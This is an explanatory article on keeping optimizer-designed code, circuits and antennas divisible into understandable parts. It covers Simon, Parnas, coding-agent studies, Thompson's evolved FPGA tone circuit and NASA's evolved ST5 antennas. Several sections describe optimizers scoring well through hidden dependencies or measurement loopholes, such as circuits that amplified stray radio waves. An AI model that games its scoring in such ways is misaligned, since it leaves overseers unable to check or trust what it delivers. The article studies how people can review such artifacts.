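# Keeping AI-designed code, circuits and devices divisible into parts people can understand

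## Why people build in parts, and why an optimizer need not

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that people can understand, test and replace one at a time. A mechanic can change a car's alternator without knowing how the gearbox works, because the two connect in only a few known places. Most engineering depends on such divisions. A circuit board has separate chips, a program has separate files and functions, and people who maintain one part seldom need to know how another works inside.

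For a long time, people drew these divisions themselves as they designed. Automatic methods now do much of the designing. Evolutionary algorithms have produced circuits and antennas, trained neural networks have produced radio chips, and coding agents (language models that edit files, run programs and tests, and repeat until a task is done) have written programs of a million lines. Each of these is an optimizer, an automatic process that searches for designs that score well on a stated measure. The artifact is the thing it designs, such as a program, a circuit or an antenna. An optimizer can reach a high score with an artifact that has no parts an engineer would recognise, and whoever has to check or repair it then can't take the usual approach of examining it part by part.

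### Near-decomposability

The best-known argument for why complex things come in parts is Herbert Simon's story of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Each builds watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus adds the parts one by one, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the phone. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, for a total of 111 assemblies.

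If each added part carries a one per cent chance of an interruption, Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts in about 44 of every million attempts, and he loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption. Hora completes nine assemblies in ten and loses about five parts' worth. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. The exact expectation is closer to 2,000, but the argument still holds. Simon concluded that, among possible complex forms, hierarchies are the ones that have time to evolve.

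The watches show why parts help a builder. Simon used a building to show why they also help someone who studies the finished thing. Its outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. A few hours later the cubicles within each room agree, though the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building is at one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is then enough to follow the whole building.

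Simon called a system like this nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions inside its parts are strong and those between parts are weak but not negligible. The definition can be made exact with a table, sorted by room, of the rate at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles per degree of difference. The large numbers all fall into square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small limit, ε. A smaller ε admits fewer systems, but Simon pointed out that even a loose one admits very few of the systems anyone could think of, although nature is full of nearly decomposable systems. He also allowed for another explanation of why we see so many, which is that complex systems without a hierarchy "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding".

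Grouping components into modules reduces the number of relations a reader has to consider. A system of 100 components has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairwise interactions. If the components are sorted into ten modules of ten, each module has 45 pairs inside it, or 450 in all, and the modules form another 45 pairs with one another. The total is 495, a tenth of the original number. The reduction is greater in larger systems. Hora's watch has 1,000 parts and 499,500 possible pairs, but its 111 assemblies have 45 pairs each, or 4,995 in all, about a hundredth of the original number.

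This arithmetic holds only if the modules affect one another in the known ways and no others. Otherwise, the reader cannot safely skip the 4,500 pairs that lie across module boundaries in the example with 100 components. One undeclared connection between two modules brings the 10 × 10 = 100 pairs between them back into question, and the design may not show which two modules are connected.

### Hiding decisions behind interfaces

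Simon described boundaries in systems that already exist. The software engineer David Parnas discussed where programmers should put them in a 1972 paper, *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. Parnas compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, rotates each so that every word in turn comes first, and lists all the rotated lines alphabetically.

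The obvious design has one module for each step: read, rotate, sort and print. All of them use the same tables in memory. In the other design, each module hides one design decision from the rest. For example, only one module handles how the lines are stored, and the others get the lines by calling its functions. Both designs produce the same index, but if a programmer changes how the lines are stored, every module in the first design has to change, compared with only one in the second.

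Under this rule, which became known as information hiding, designers list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and put each one inside a module, where other modules cannot depend on it. A module, in this sense, is a part whose inner workings a person can ignore if they know its interface. The interface is the set of stated ways in which one part may affect another. Parts can also affect one another in unstated ways, such as when two functions change the same variable or two circuits draw on the same power supply.

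### What a score on behaviour rewards

An optimizer repeatedly produces a candidate, measures it, and uses the result to choose what to try next. In an evolutionary algorithm, the measure is a fitness function, which decides which designs survive to be copied with random changes. For a coding agent, it is usually a set of tests. In both cases the score depends on what the artifact does, so two artifacts that behave the same way get the same score, even if their internal structures differ.

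Nearly decomposable designs are a small minority of all designs, so an optimizer that ignores structure has many more tangled designs to land on. Boundaries between parts also rule out some interactions. Because modular designs are a subset of all designs, the best score overall is at least as high as the best modular score, and it is higher wherever a forbidden interaction would be useful.

The watchmaker parable doesn't show that an optimizer will find hierarchies first. Hora's advantage comes from half-built watches falling apart when work is interrupted, whereas an evolutionary algorithm on a computer stores complete candidates and loses none of them to interruptions. Its stable intermediate form is any design that scores well enough to survive, and such a design need not be a subassembly of anything. Simulations in a 2001 conference abstract from ISHPSSB, a society for the history and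 philosophy of biology, directly contradicted Simon's expectation. Selection tied together even apparently unrelated elements through interactions that spanned the whole organism.

Biologists have long worked with systems that are hard to divide into parts. In a 1970 passage quoted by the philosopher Wimsatt, the ecologist Richard Levins distinguished "composed" systems, such as an engineer's circuit, from "evolved" ones. An engineer can completely specify each part of a composed system by studying that part alone. The parts of an evolved system have changed together and "are not even obviously separable". Wimsatt argues that such a system may need to be divided in several complementary ways. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single functional decomposition, an account that assigns each part its own job.

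Programs with very different structures can get similar test scores. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from their documentation and a working copy, then scored the results on hidden tests. On three hard programs, the model GPT-5.6 Sol working alone typically wrote a single file of about 4,200 lines and passed 75.2% of the tests. At equal cost, a main agent that could delegate to subagents typically wrote 20 files and passed 77.7%. Scores this close give an optimizer little reason to prefer either structure.

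Those are medians, and one of the three programs does not fit them. On delta, a tool that displays the differences between files, the lone agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, and its version did clearly worse than one split into 22 files, even at equal cost. The researchers suspect that the modular structure helped, but did not test this.

### Reasons to keep the parts

People divide code into files and named functions, and an optimizer trained on their code will tend to start from the same habits. Lyu and colleagues found that this tendency grew from one model to the next without any instruction to divide the code. On the same three programs, a lone agent running the newer GPT-6.1 Sol typically wrote 21 files, compared with one for its predecessor and 99 in the human originals. The newer model's functions were also simpler, with a mean cyclomatic complexity (one plus the number of branches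 in a function) of 17.6, down from 25.6 but still above the human figure of 4.5. The study does not establish why the newer model divides its code more, and imitation of human code is only one possible explanation.

Habit is not enough to maintain information hiding, which depends on knowing why a boundary is where it is, a reason the code often doesn't record. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) notes that AI-generated code does not automatically respect hidden design decisions or the long-standing rationale behind them.

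Another reason to build in parts is that the artifact may have to keep changing. The online essay *Evolution of Modularity* states as a general rule that a system's modularity evolves to match that of its environment. Its contrasting example is the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins. The ribosome's task hardly ever varies, and most of its pieces have no obvious job of their own. The press materials for *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, a study of simulated evolution, question biologists' long-held assumption that modules arose simply because modular organisms could respond to change faster.

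For coding agents, the benefit of tidy code is measurable but, so far, small. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of codebases, each with a clean and a messy version that behaved identically, and ran Claude Code on 33 tasks in both versions. Over 660 trials, the pass rate did not change. On clean code, the agent used 7 to 8% fewer tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. (Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the tool that defined "clean" in the experiment.) *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), which used competitive-programming exercises, also suggests that unhealthy code may use up more of a model's context. An agent therefore has some reason to keep its code in order if it must pay for its own tokens over years of maintenance,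 but none if it is scored once, on whether the tests pass.

The harm from neglect shows up later and in less obvious places. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the bodies of functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept the versions that passed the same tests as the human originals. They then gave agents a further task that built on either the agent-written or the human-written code. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agents succeeded less often on agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The usual measures of structural complexity did not explain the gap. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted it better, so the result is weak evidence about tangled structure and stronger evidence about behaviour that the tests did not check.

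Dividing a design into parts can also speed up the search for it, if each part can be tested separately. Simon illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who learns only whether the door opens must try about fifty billion billion combinations on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500 trials. Tests of single functions provide the same kind of feedback as the clicks, but they are possible only when the artifact has separate functions to test.

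### Four properties that come apart

"Well designed" can mean four things, none of which guarantees the others: an artifact has modules, a person can understand it, it passes its tests, or someone has proved that it meets its specification, which states what it must do but not how.

A system can be divided into parts without being understandable, reliable or proven correct. For example, a speech translator may consist of three trained networks that transcribe, translate and read aloud. They pass plain text to one another, so an engineer can replace any one of them. Yet nobody can explain how the translation network chooses a word, the whole system may fail on an unfamiliar dialect, and no proof covers it. A system can also be understandable without having the other properties. A one-line rule that makes every fourth year a leap year is easy to understand, but it has no separate parts and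 wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year.

The circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip in 1996 could tell two tones apart, as its fitness function required, but it had no parts a designer would recognise and came with no proof that it worked. A computer can prove that a circuit no one can read gives the same output as a reference design for every possible input. But a proof covers only what the specification states. If the specification of a sorting routine asks only for output in ascending order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets it, even though it would fail a basic test.

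Understanding also depends on how much time people have. An artifact is reviewable when a competent person can judge it, part by part, in the time available, so even a clear program can be too long to review.

Anyone who receives an artifact from an optimizer therefore needs to know where its boundaries lie, who set them, what crosses them unseen, and how people or programs check the result. Two failures in experiments by Lyu and colleagues show why. In a rebuild of the interpreter for the programming language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. The boundaries were clear, but two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent was assigned to provide it. This missing access accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that this version failed and a single agent's one-file version passed.

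The other failure came in a rebuild of solar, a compiler for the language Solidity. The main agent added an error check to code that every input passes through. The new check rejected any string followed by a line break, and every line that imports another file contains such a string. The agent then ran 27 tests of its own, all on one-line programs.

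## The tone-detecting circuit evolved on an FPGA

Lyu and colleagues could trace both of those failures by reading source code. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a tone-detecting circuit that was harder to analyze, because some of its components affected the output although no wire led from them to it. By 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell could explain most of how the circuit worked, but they had not identified the physical effect its timing depended on.

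### The chip and the task

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip made of many small, identical cells. Bits in an on-chip memory determine what each cell does and where it gets its signals, so a computer can turn the same chip into a different circuit by writing new bits. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) used a Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 × 64 cells. Each cell connects to its neighbours to the north, east, south and west, and contains a function unit that can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR. A cell can also pass a signal straight across from one neighbour to another while its function unit does something unrelated.

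Thompson used a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. Eighteen bits set the function and connections of each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits described a complete circuit. The evolutionary algorithm copied and mutated this string, called the genotype. No string could damage the chip, because the chip's internal connections all run in one direction and two outputs can never be connected to each other. The algorithm could therefore try any of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings.

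The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can easily do this by counting ticks between one rise of the wave and the next. Thompson supplied no clock, and no external resistors or capacitors that could have timed the input. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the two waves repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, around five orders of magnitude more slowly. He reported that many people thought the task couldn't be done.

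### Five thousand generations

The first population consisted of 50 random strings. To score one, a desktop PC loaded it into the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An integrator, a small circuit that adds up voltage over time, measured the output during each burst. Thompson then calculated

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × S₁ − k₂ × S₁₀ |

where S₁ is the sum of the five integrator readings for the 1 kHz tone and S₁₀ is the sum for the 10 kHz tone. A circuit scores well if its average output differs greatly between the tones, and because of the absolute value, either tone may be the one that gives the high output.

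Thompson adjusted the constants to k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973 so that circuits that merely connected the input to the output scored zero. With both constants at 1, these circuits earned some credit because the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and evolution got stuck there. Earlier experiments had failed because their scoring method checked only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, so it could not register the very small improvements that evolution needed.

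The best circuit in each generation passed unchanged into the next. The other 49 came from parents selected by rank, and the top circuit had on average twice as many offspring as the median one. Crossover, which splices the strings of two parents at a single point, had a probability of 0.7, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

At the start, the best circuit held its output at 5 volts whatever the input was, and only noise lifted its score above zero. By generation 220, the best circuit was copying its input to its output. By generation 1,100, the output stayed almost perfectly high for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz tone. That behaviour had gone by generation 1,400, and Thompson wrote that the new waveforms would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". At generation 2,800, the output was low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, apart from some rapid glitching.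 The last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100, and another 1,000 generations brought no visible change.

Testing took almost all the time. At five seconds per circuit, testing 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations takes about two weeks, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

### Cells without a wire to the output

Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 and looked for the cells it used. He first traced every path of wires that led to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. Then he clamped cells, fixing the output of a cell's function unit at a constant 0 or 1. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it and repeated the fitness test. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another, building up the largest set of cells that the circuit could do without.

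These tests were longer than the ones used during evolution, but they still missed some effects. In the top left corner, clamping any single cell made too little difference to measure, but clamping all of them together noticeably worsened the circuit's performance. Thompson checked these cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes.

The search left a working core of 32 cells. Some of the cells that he could not clamp without harm, which he shaded grey in his diagram, had no path of wires to the output. Clamping a grey cell in the top left corner had only a small effect, such as stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. The grey cell at the bottom right mattered far more. Its function output went nowhere, because no neighbour took it as an input, yet the circuit worked badly once Thompson clamped it. (Two active connections also ran through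 this cell, but the clamp did not touch them.)

Thompson suggested that the grey cells might act on their neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. Either way, the circuit depended on effects missing from its wiring diagram, so someone who read the diagram perfectly would still have deleted cells the circuit needed.

### Why human designers forbid such circuits

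Thompson wrote that a person designing a circuit like this on paper would have to consider coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon at every stage of the work. Engineers avoid this by breaking the system into smaller parts that they can understand individually, and by restricting how those parts interact so that they can understand the interactions too. They then repeat the process at higher levels, so that each group of parts becomes a single part in a larger design.

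Digital logic is itself a restriction of this kind. A logic gate is an amplifier whose output passes through every voltage between low and high as it switches. Designers can treat that output as a 0 or a 1 only if the gate has time to settle before its inputs change again. They therefore let a signal loop back and affect its own source only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock. Thompson's circuit had many loops without this control, and its gates did not behave as logic gates.

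An evolutionary algorithm that tests every variation on real silicon does not need the equations, and so does not need the restrictions. Thompson called the lack of modularity "unsurprising", because nothing in the genetic encoding favoured modules. The fitness formula did not select for them either.

Similar tangles appeared in circuits evolved in simulations that left out most of the physics, so the physics of the chip alone doesn't explain them. *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley's survey of the field, describes a slow oscillator that Thompson evolved from simulated logic gates. A graph-partitioning program, which looks for clusters densely connected inside and sparsely connected to each other, found no significant modules in it. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a loudspeaker filter that John Koza's group evolved in simulation. An engineer would build this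 as two independent filters, one for the high notes and one for the low, but the evolved version had many connections between the two sides.

The tangled circuit's advantage was its small size. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that it used significantly less silicon than a human designer would need for the same problem, though he admitted that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". He reported no conventional design for comparison.

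### Heat, a new position and a new chip

The circuit had no time reference except the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. During evolution the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of about 31 °C, and across that range the circuit worked perfectly. Thompson then heated it with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. At 43.0 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts, and at 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. The circuit still responded to pitch, but the frequencies at which its output switched had moved, so the two test tones no longer fell safely on either side of the boundary.

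He also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previous best individual lost about 7% of its fitness, but another came within 0.1% of perfect, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. The circuit had depended on one patch of silicon, but further evolution easily removed that dependence. An engineer making the same repair by hand would not have known which of the 1,800 bits to change.

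In 1996, Thompson asked whether the circuit would work on a second chip of the same type, but he addressed this only indirectly, by changing the region of the chip that the circuit used. He and Layzell reported a direct test in 1999, in which the circuit performed worse on another, nominally identical chip.

### Taking the circuit apart

Thompson and Layzell began their analysis with the possibility that the circuit could not be divided into functional parts, so they asked narrower questions, above all whether it would keep working for a long time. They noted that some of their methods had more in common with neuroscience than with electronics.

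The researchers changed the input signals, the temperature and parts of the circuit itself. They also routed internal signals, one at a time, to a pin where they could measure them, though the extra connection sometimes altered or destroyed the circuit's behaviour. They simulated the circuit, rebuilt it from separate small chips, and monitored its power consumption, which in this kind of chip rises with the activity inside. They also searched back through the evolutionary record for the first ancestor that had responded to frequency at all.

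The researchers drew a logic diagram with three parts by treating every cell as an ordinary logic gate, though they knew this was only partly true. Parts A and B contain loops, and part C contains another loop that provides the circuit's output. When the input is high, it sets off a cascade in which gates such as AND and OR each receive a value that fixes their output regardless of their other inputs. This breaks every loop in A and B, and both parts stop changing within 20 nanoseconds. Part C also settles and holds the output steady.

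The output changed only after the input fell. Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit was responding to the length of each high pulse, which was 500 microseconds for the slower tone and 50 for the faster. They also found that it settled on the correct output within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. It could classify even a single pulse, which it had not been evolved to do. But the circuit was inactive throughout the pulse, so it was hard to see how its output could depend on the pulse's length.

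The researchers found this hard to believe and tried to disprove it. Power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was working correctly and saw no activity. They also designed a detector from two spare cells, in case very short spikes were circulating unseen, but it detected none. Neither the simulation nor the version built from separate chips could tell the tones apart.

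The best clue came from the ancestor, whose output oscillated after each pulse at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency, even though the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed only details such as where a cell took an input that it did not use, so the difference in behavior had to come from the physical chip and not from the logic.

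In the final circuit, part A begins to oscillate when a pulse ends, and for the first 100 nanoseconds the oscillation differs according to the pulse's length. Parts B and C convert that difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this conversion well enough to reproduce it in simulation. The conversion depends on precise delays in the connections from A to B and C, and the grey cells all lie on or beside those connections. Varying the delays in simulation had a similar effect to interfering with the grey cells, which largely explains why these cells mattered even though they were unconnected.

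They could not explain how the length of the pulse sets the starting state of part A. They ruled out circulating signals, heat from the circuit itself and metastability, a condition in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that some unintended capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but said they could not yet be sure.

The circuit did have parts with describable jobs, though Gordon and Bentley say it took months of analysis to find them. These parts are still poor modules, because nobody could replace part A with another oscillator, or move it a few cells away, and expect B and C to keep working.

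Thompson and Layzell concluded that the circuit was highly unlikely to misbehave in the long term. Even simple dynamical systems can run normally for a long time and then change abruptly, and an algorithm that tests each candidate for five seconds would not detect this. In this circuit, however, every high half of the input wave forces all the logic into the same stable state, at least a thousand times a second, so it cannot drift slowly into a new pattern. This is not a proof, because the logic state does not capture the unexplained timing effect, and the reset does not counter ageing or changes in temperature. For critical uses, Thompson and Layzell proposed surrounding an evolved circuit with a simpler mechanism that resets it after a failure. Engineers might be able to verify that mechanism formally, even if they could not verify the circuit.

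### What popular accounts add

Thompson's circuit became a favourite story about machines that nobody understands, and some retellings changed the details. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) says the circuit had 37 gates, five of them disconnected, and that disabling any one of the five stopped it from telling the tones apart. Thompson's paper gives 32 cells, and the figure of 37 may come from adding the five to the 32. The paper also reports that only one of the grey cells caused severe damage when disabled, and that those in the top left corner had small effects.

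The same article says magnetic fields are the most likely link between the grey cells and the rest. Thompson had mentioned electromagnetic coupling as one of two possibilities. The later analysis traced the grey cells' influence to signal delays, without settling its physical cause. Davidson's magazine article *Creatures from Primordial Silicon* describes a circuit that distinguishes the spoken words "go" and "stop", and Damn Interesting says the tone circuit could do this after a few hundred more generations. Neither Thompson's 1996 paper nor the 1999 analysis covers speech.

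The people who analyzed the tone circuit did not trust the process that designed it, and they answered the question that mattered most for using the circuit while part of its mechanism was still unknown. Their work points away from the broader lesson that Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) drew, that evolutionary designers "must trust the entire design process".

### The evolved radio

FPGAs were poorly suited to studying such effects, because test equipment can't measure most of what happens inside them. Layzell therefore built what he called an evolvable motherboard, a grid of electronic switches that connects plug-in components in any combination. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) describes how Layzell used it to evolve oscillators from ten transistors, without capacitors, with a target frequency of 25 kHz.

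Ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation would have given evolution no differences to select on. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even when the signal was noise. Of 20 runs, ten produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, and over the two-millisecond test these waves were steady enough to be scored as an oscillation. The tracks of the printed circuit board, attached to an open switch, served as the aerial.

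As with the grey cells, the circuit depended on an unstated connection, but this one ran outside the circuit altogether. In earlier experiments, Layzell's circuits had stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope that was measuring them, because current had been flowing to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Even the successful ones were hard to explain. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included all the expected stray capacitance failed to oscillate.

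*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reported a similar result to the Sussex laboratory's. The frequencies of its FPGA oscillators depended on the temperature and on the individual chip.

### Evolving on several chips at once

If a circuit comes to depend on conditions that stay constant during its evolution, one remedy is to vary those conditions. In 1996, Thompson had proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on how well it did under all of these conditions. Exploiting a quirk of one chip would then add little to a circuit's score. The chips could run in parallel, so evolution would take no longer.

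Thompson developed the plan in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Gordon and Bentley, he continued evolving the final population from the tone experiment on five FPGAs, which he held at the extremes of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate. Evolution produced some robustness in four of five cases.

In a later experiment, Thompson and Layzell again tested candidates under varied conditions, but this time they also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuits could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and a purely digital simulation of it behaved exactly as the real circuit did. No simulation had ever reproduced the original. An engineer could therefore study the new circuit reliably on a computer, although nobody had imposed the rules of digital design. It is unclear how much the clock and the varied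 conditions each contributed, since the new circuit had both and the original had neither.

The circuit was easy to simulate but still unconventional. Its simulated waveforms contained many transient signals, which led Thompson to suggest that evolution can find kinds of digital circuit that human designers would not consider. Evolving circuits on varied hardware penalises hidden dependence on one chip, but the resulting circuits may still have no modules.

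### Repetitions on a modern chip

Work of this kind largely stopped around 2000. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) attributes this to the end of the XC6200 series, the family to which Thompson's chip belonged. Xilinx had published exactly what each configuration bit did. Manufacturers later kept this information secret and encrypted the configuration files, so researchers could no longer mutate them meaningfully. Other researchers have blamed slow testing and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits.

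The revival became possible after other engineers worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues used a block of 96 cells without a clock, and restricted each cell to a single logic function with signals from at most two of its eight neighbours. They repeated one of Thompson's earlier tasks, an oscillator with a set frequency, and their algorithm reached the maximum score in about 75 generations. However, the score was based on a count of pulses over one second, and an oscilloscope showed that the pulses were irregular and their frequency strayed from the target by up to 100 Hz.

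They then loaded the evolved oscillator into three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, a very different frequency from the original. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised its frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. It worked normally again once it cooled. After being refrigerated at 7 °C, it produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up.

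As a control, Whitley and colleagues also designed an unclocked oscillator by hand, a loop of cells in which each one triggers the next, and ran it on four chips. It worked on all of them, at frequencies between 9.365 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. Differences between chips that only changed the frequency of the hand-designed oscillator may have been enough to stop the evolved circuit, although the two designs were not matched in any other way. When they published, the researchers were still working on repeating the tone discriminator, whose experiments take far longer.

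## Evolved antennas and AI-designed radio chips

No simulation ever reproduced Thompson's original circuit, so the only way to learn what a candidate did was to load it into the chip. Antennas are more predictable, because software can solve the equations of electromagnetism to calculate how a bent wire will radiate before anyone builds it. Evolved antennas flew on NASA satellites in 2006, and researchers at Princeton University have since used a related method to design metal structures for radio chips. These shapes have no separate parts either, and engineers judge them by their behavior at the terminals, where signals enter and leave.

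### What the satellites needed

Space Technology 5 (ST5) was a NASA mission of three satellites, each about half a metre across and 25 kg in weight, built to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic field. Each satellite had one antenna on top and one underneath. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the requirements for these antennas. The antennas had to fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm in height and diameter and weigh less than 165 grams, but the gain and impedance requirements were harder to meet.

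Gain is how strongly an antenna radiates in a given direction compared with an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions. A gain of 0 decibels means equally strong, and a negative gain means weaker. The mission required a gain of at least 0 decibels at every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis, all the way round.

The impedance requirement limits how much of the signal bounces back where the antenna meets its feed line. Engineers measure this with the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), the highest voltage along the line divided by the lowest. A ratio of 1 means no reflection. The mission allowed a VSWR of up to 1.2 at the transmitting frequency of 8.47 GHz and up to 1.5 at the receiving frequency of 7.21 GHz. At those limits, about 0.8% and 4% of the power is lost to reflection.

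NASA had already hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, which designed a quadrifilar helix, an antenna of four wires wound around a common axis. The antenna did not strictly meet the required gain pattern. The laboratory had aimed instead for a second list of desired values, with more gain near the horizon, and the mission's managers accepted the result.

### Two ways to describe a bent wire

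Lohn's team decided from past experience that the antenna would have four identical arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next. An evolutionary algorithm designed one arm, and a program added three copies.

The team ran two evolutionary algorithms with different encodings. The first used a tree of construction commands, in effect a small program for building an arm. One command added a straight wire of a given length and radius, and three others rotated the building direction around the x, y or z axis. The arm branched wherever the tree did. The second encoding, which did not allow branching, was a list of real numbers with three coordinates for each joint, so an arm with four segments took 12 numbers.

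Neither encoding gives any stretch of wire its own function, such as handling the receiving frequency. The winning tree also contained runs of up to a dozen rotation commands where two would have set the same angle.

### Scoring an antenna

For the branching antennas, the algorithm tried to minimise

F = vswr × gain × outlier

The first factor is the product of the VSWR values at the two frequencies, after an adjustment that penalises poor values more heavily. At the transmitting frequency, for example, the program adds twice any excess over 1.15, so a VSWR of 1.3 counts as 1.6. Any value below 1.1 counts as 1.1, because further improvement was not worth pursuing.

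The other two factors start at 1 and grow with each fault in the gain pattern, which the program sampled every five degrees, in about 800 directions. The gain factor grows by a tenth of the shortfall wherever the gain is below 0.5 decibels, a target set slightly higher than required, to allow for simulation errors. The outlier factor grows by 0.1 for each direction with a gain of zero decibels or less. A single direction at −0.5 decibels raises both factors from 1 to 1.1, which increases F by 21%.

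The score for the unbranched antennas was simpler. It left out the impedance match and summed the squared shortfalls from a target of 3 decibels across all the required directions at both frequencies.

To make the branching designs tolerate manufacturing errors, the program simulated each one several times with small random changes to its joint angles and wire radii, and kept the worst score. A shape that worked only at its exact dimensions would therefore score badly. Thompson's plan to test circuits on several chips would similarly penalise a circuit that depended on one particular chip. As a side effect, the antennas tended to work over a broader range of frequencies.

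At these frequencies an ST5 satellite is 13 to 15 wavelengths wide, which makes it slow to simulate, so the team replaced it with an infinite metal plane during the evolutionary runs. They then simulated the good designs again on a plane the size and shape of the satellite's top. They built the best antenna from each algorithm and tested the prototypes, measuring the branching one in a chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

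### The measured comparison with the helix

Lohn and colleagues describe the branching antenna, ST5-3-10, as fully compliant with the mission's requirements, but its measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would comply once they had corrected the mismatch.

Later tests mounted antennas in pairs on a mock-up of the satellite, as they would be in flight. Linden, Hornby and colleagues reported an efficiency of 38% with two helices, 80% with one helix and one evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas. The evolved antenna also took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. The helix was one contractor's design and favoured gain near the horizon, so these figures don't show what a human designer could have achieved with the same targets as the algorithm.

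The helix also needed two circuits, a matching network to correct its impedance and a phasing circuit to feed its wires signals with the right relative phases. An engineer can identify each circuit and explain what it does. The evolved antenna needed neither, because its shape did both jobs. It therefore had fewer parts to build and possibly fewer that could fail, but also fewer that an engineer could check separately if something went wrong.

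### A new orbit

While ST5-3-10 was undergoing flight tests, NASA changed the launch arrangements, and the satellites would now go into a much lower orbit. The antennas now also had to cover directions near their axis, with a gain of at least −5 decibels, about a third of the reference antenna's strength.

No four-armed design could do this, because the symmetry of the arms leaves a null, a direction with no signal, straight along the axis. The engineers could deduce the null without a simulation because they had imposed the symmetry themselves, but they could not have deduced much from the shape of the evolved arm.

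They dropped the branches, which had been difficult to make precisely, and switched to a single arm. Because each satellite would spin about 40 times a minute, they wanted the gain to stay even all the way round, so they replaced the outlier factor with one based on the standard deviation of the gain at each angle from the axis. They also gave each angle its own target and weight. They evolved and built a new antenna, ST5-33-142-7, in less than a month, and a chamber test confirmed that it met the requirements. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) call the antenna the first computer-evolved hardware in space. According to a bibliographer's note on their paper, helical antennas also flew on the mission.

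When the requirements changed, the ST5 team replaced the whole antenna design, whereas Parnas's programmer could rewrite one module. The team changed the specification and ran the search again, which was practical because the search took only weeks and they trusted the simulator.

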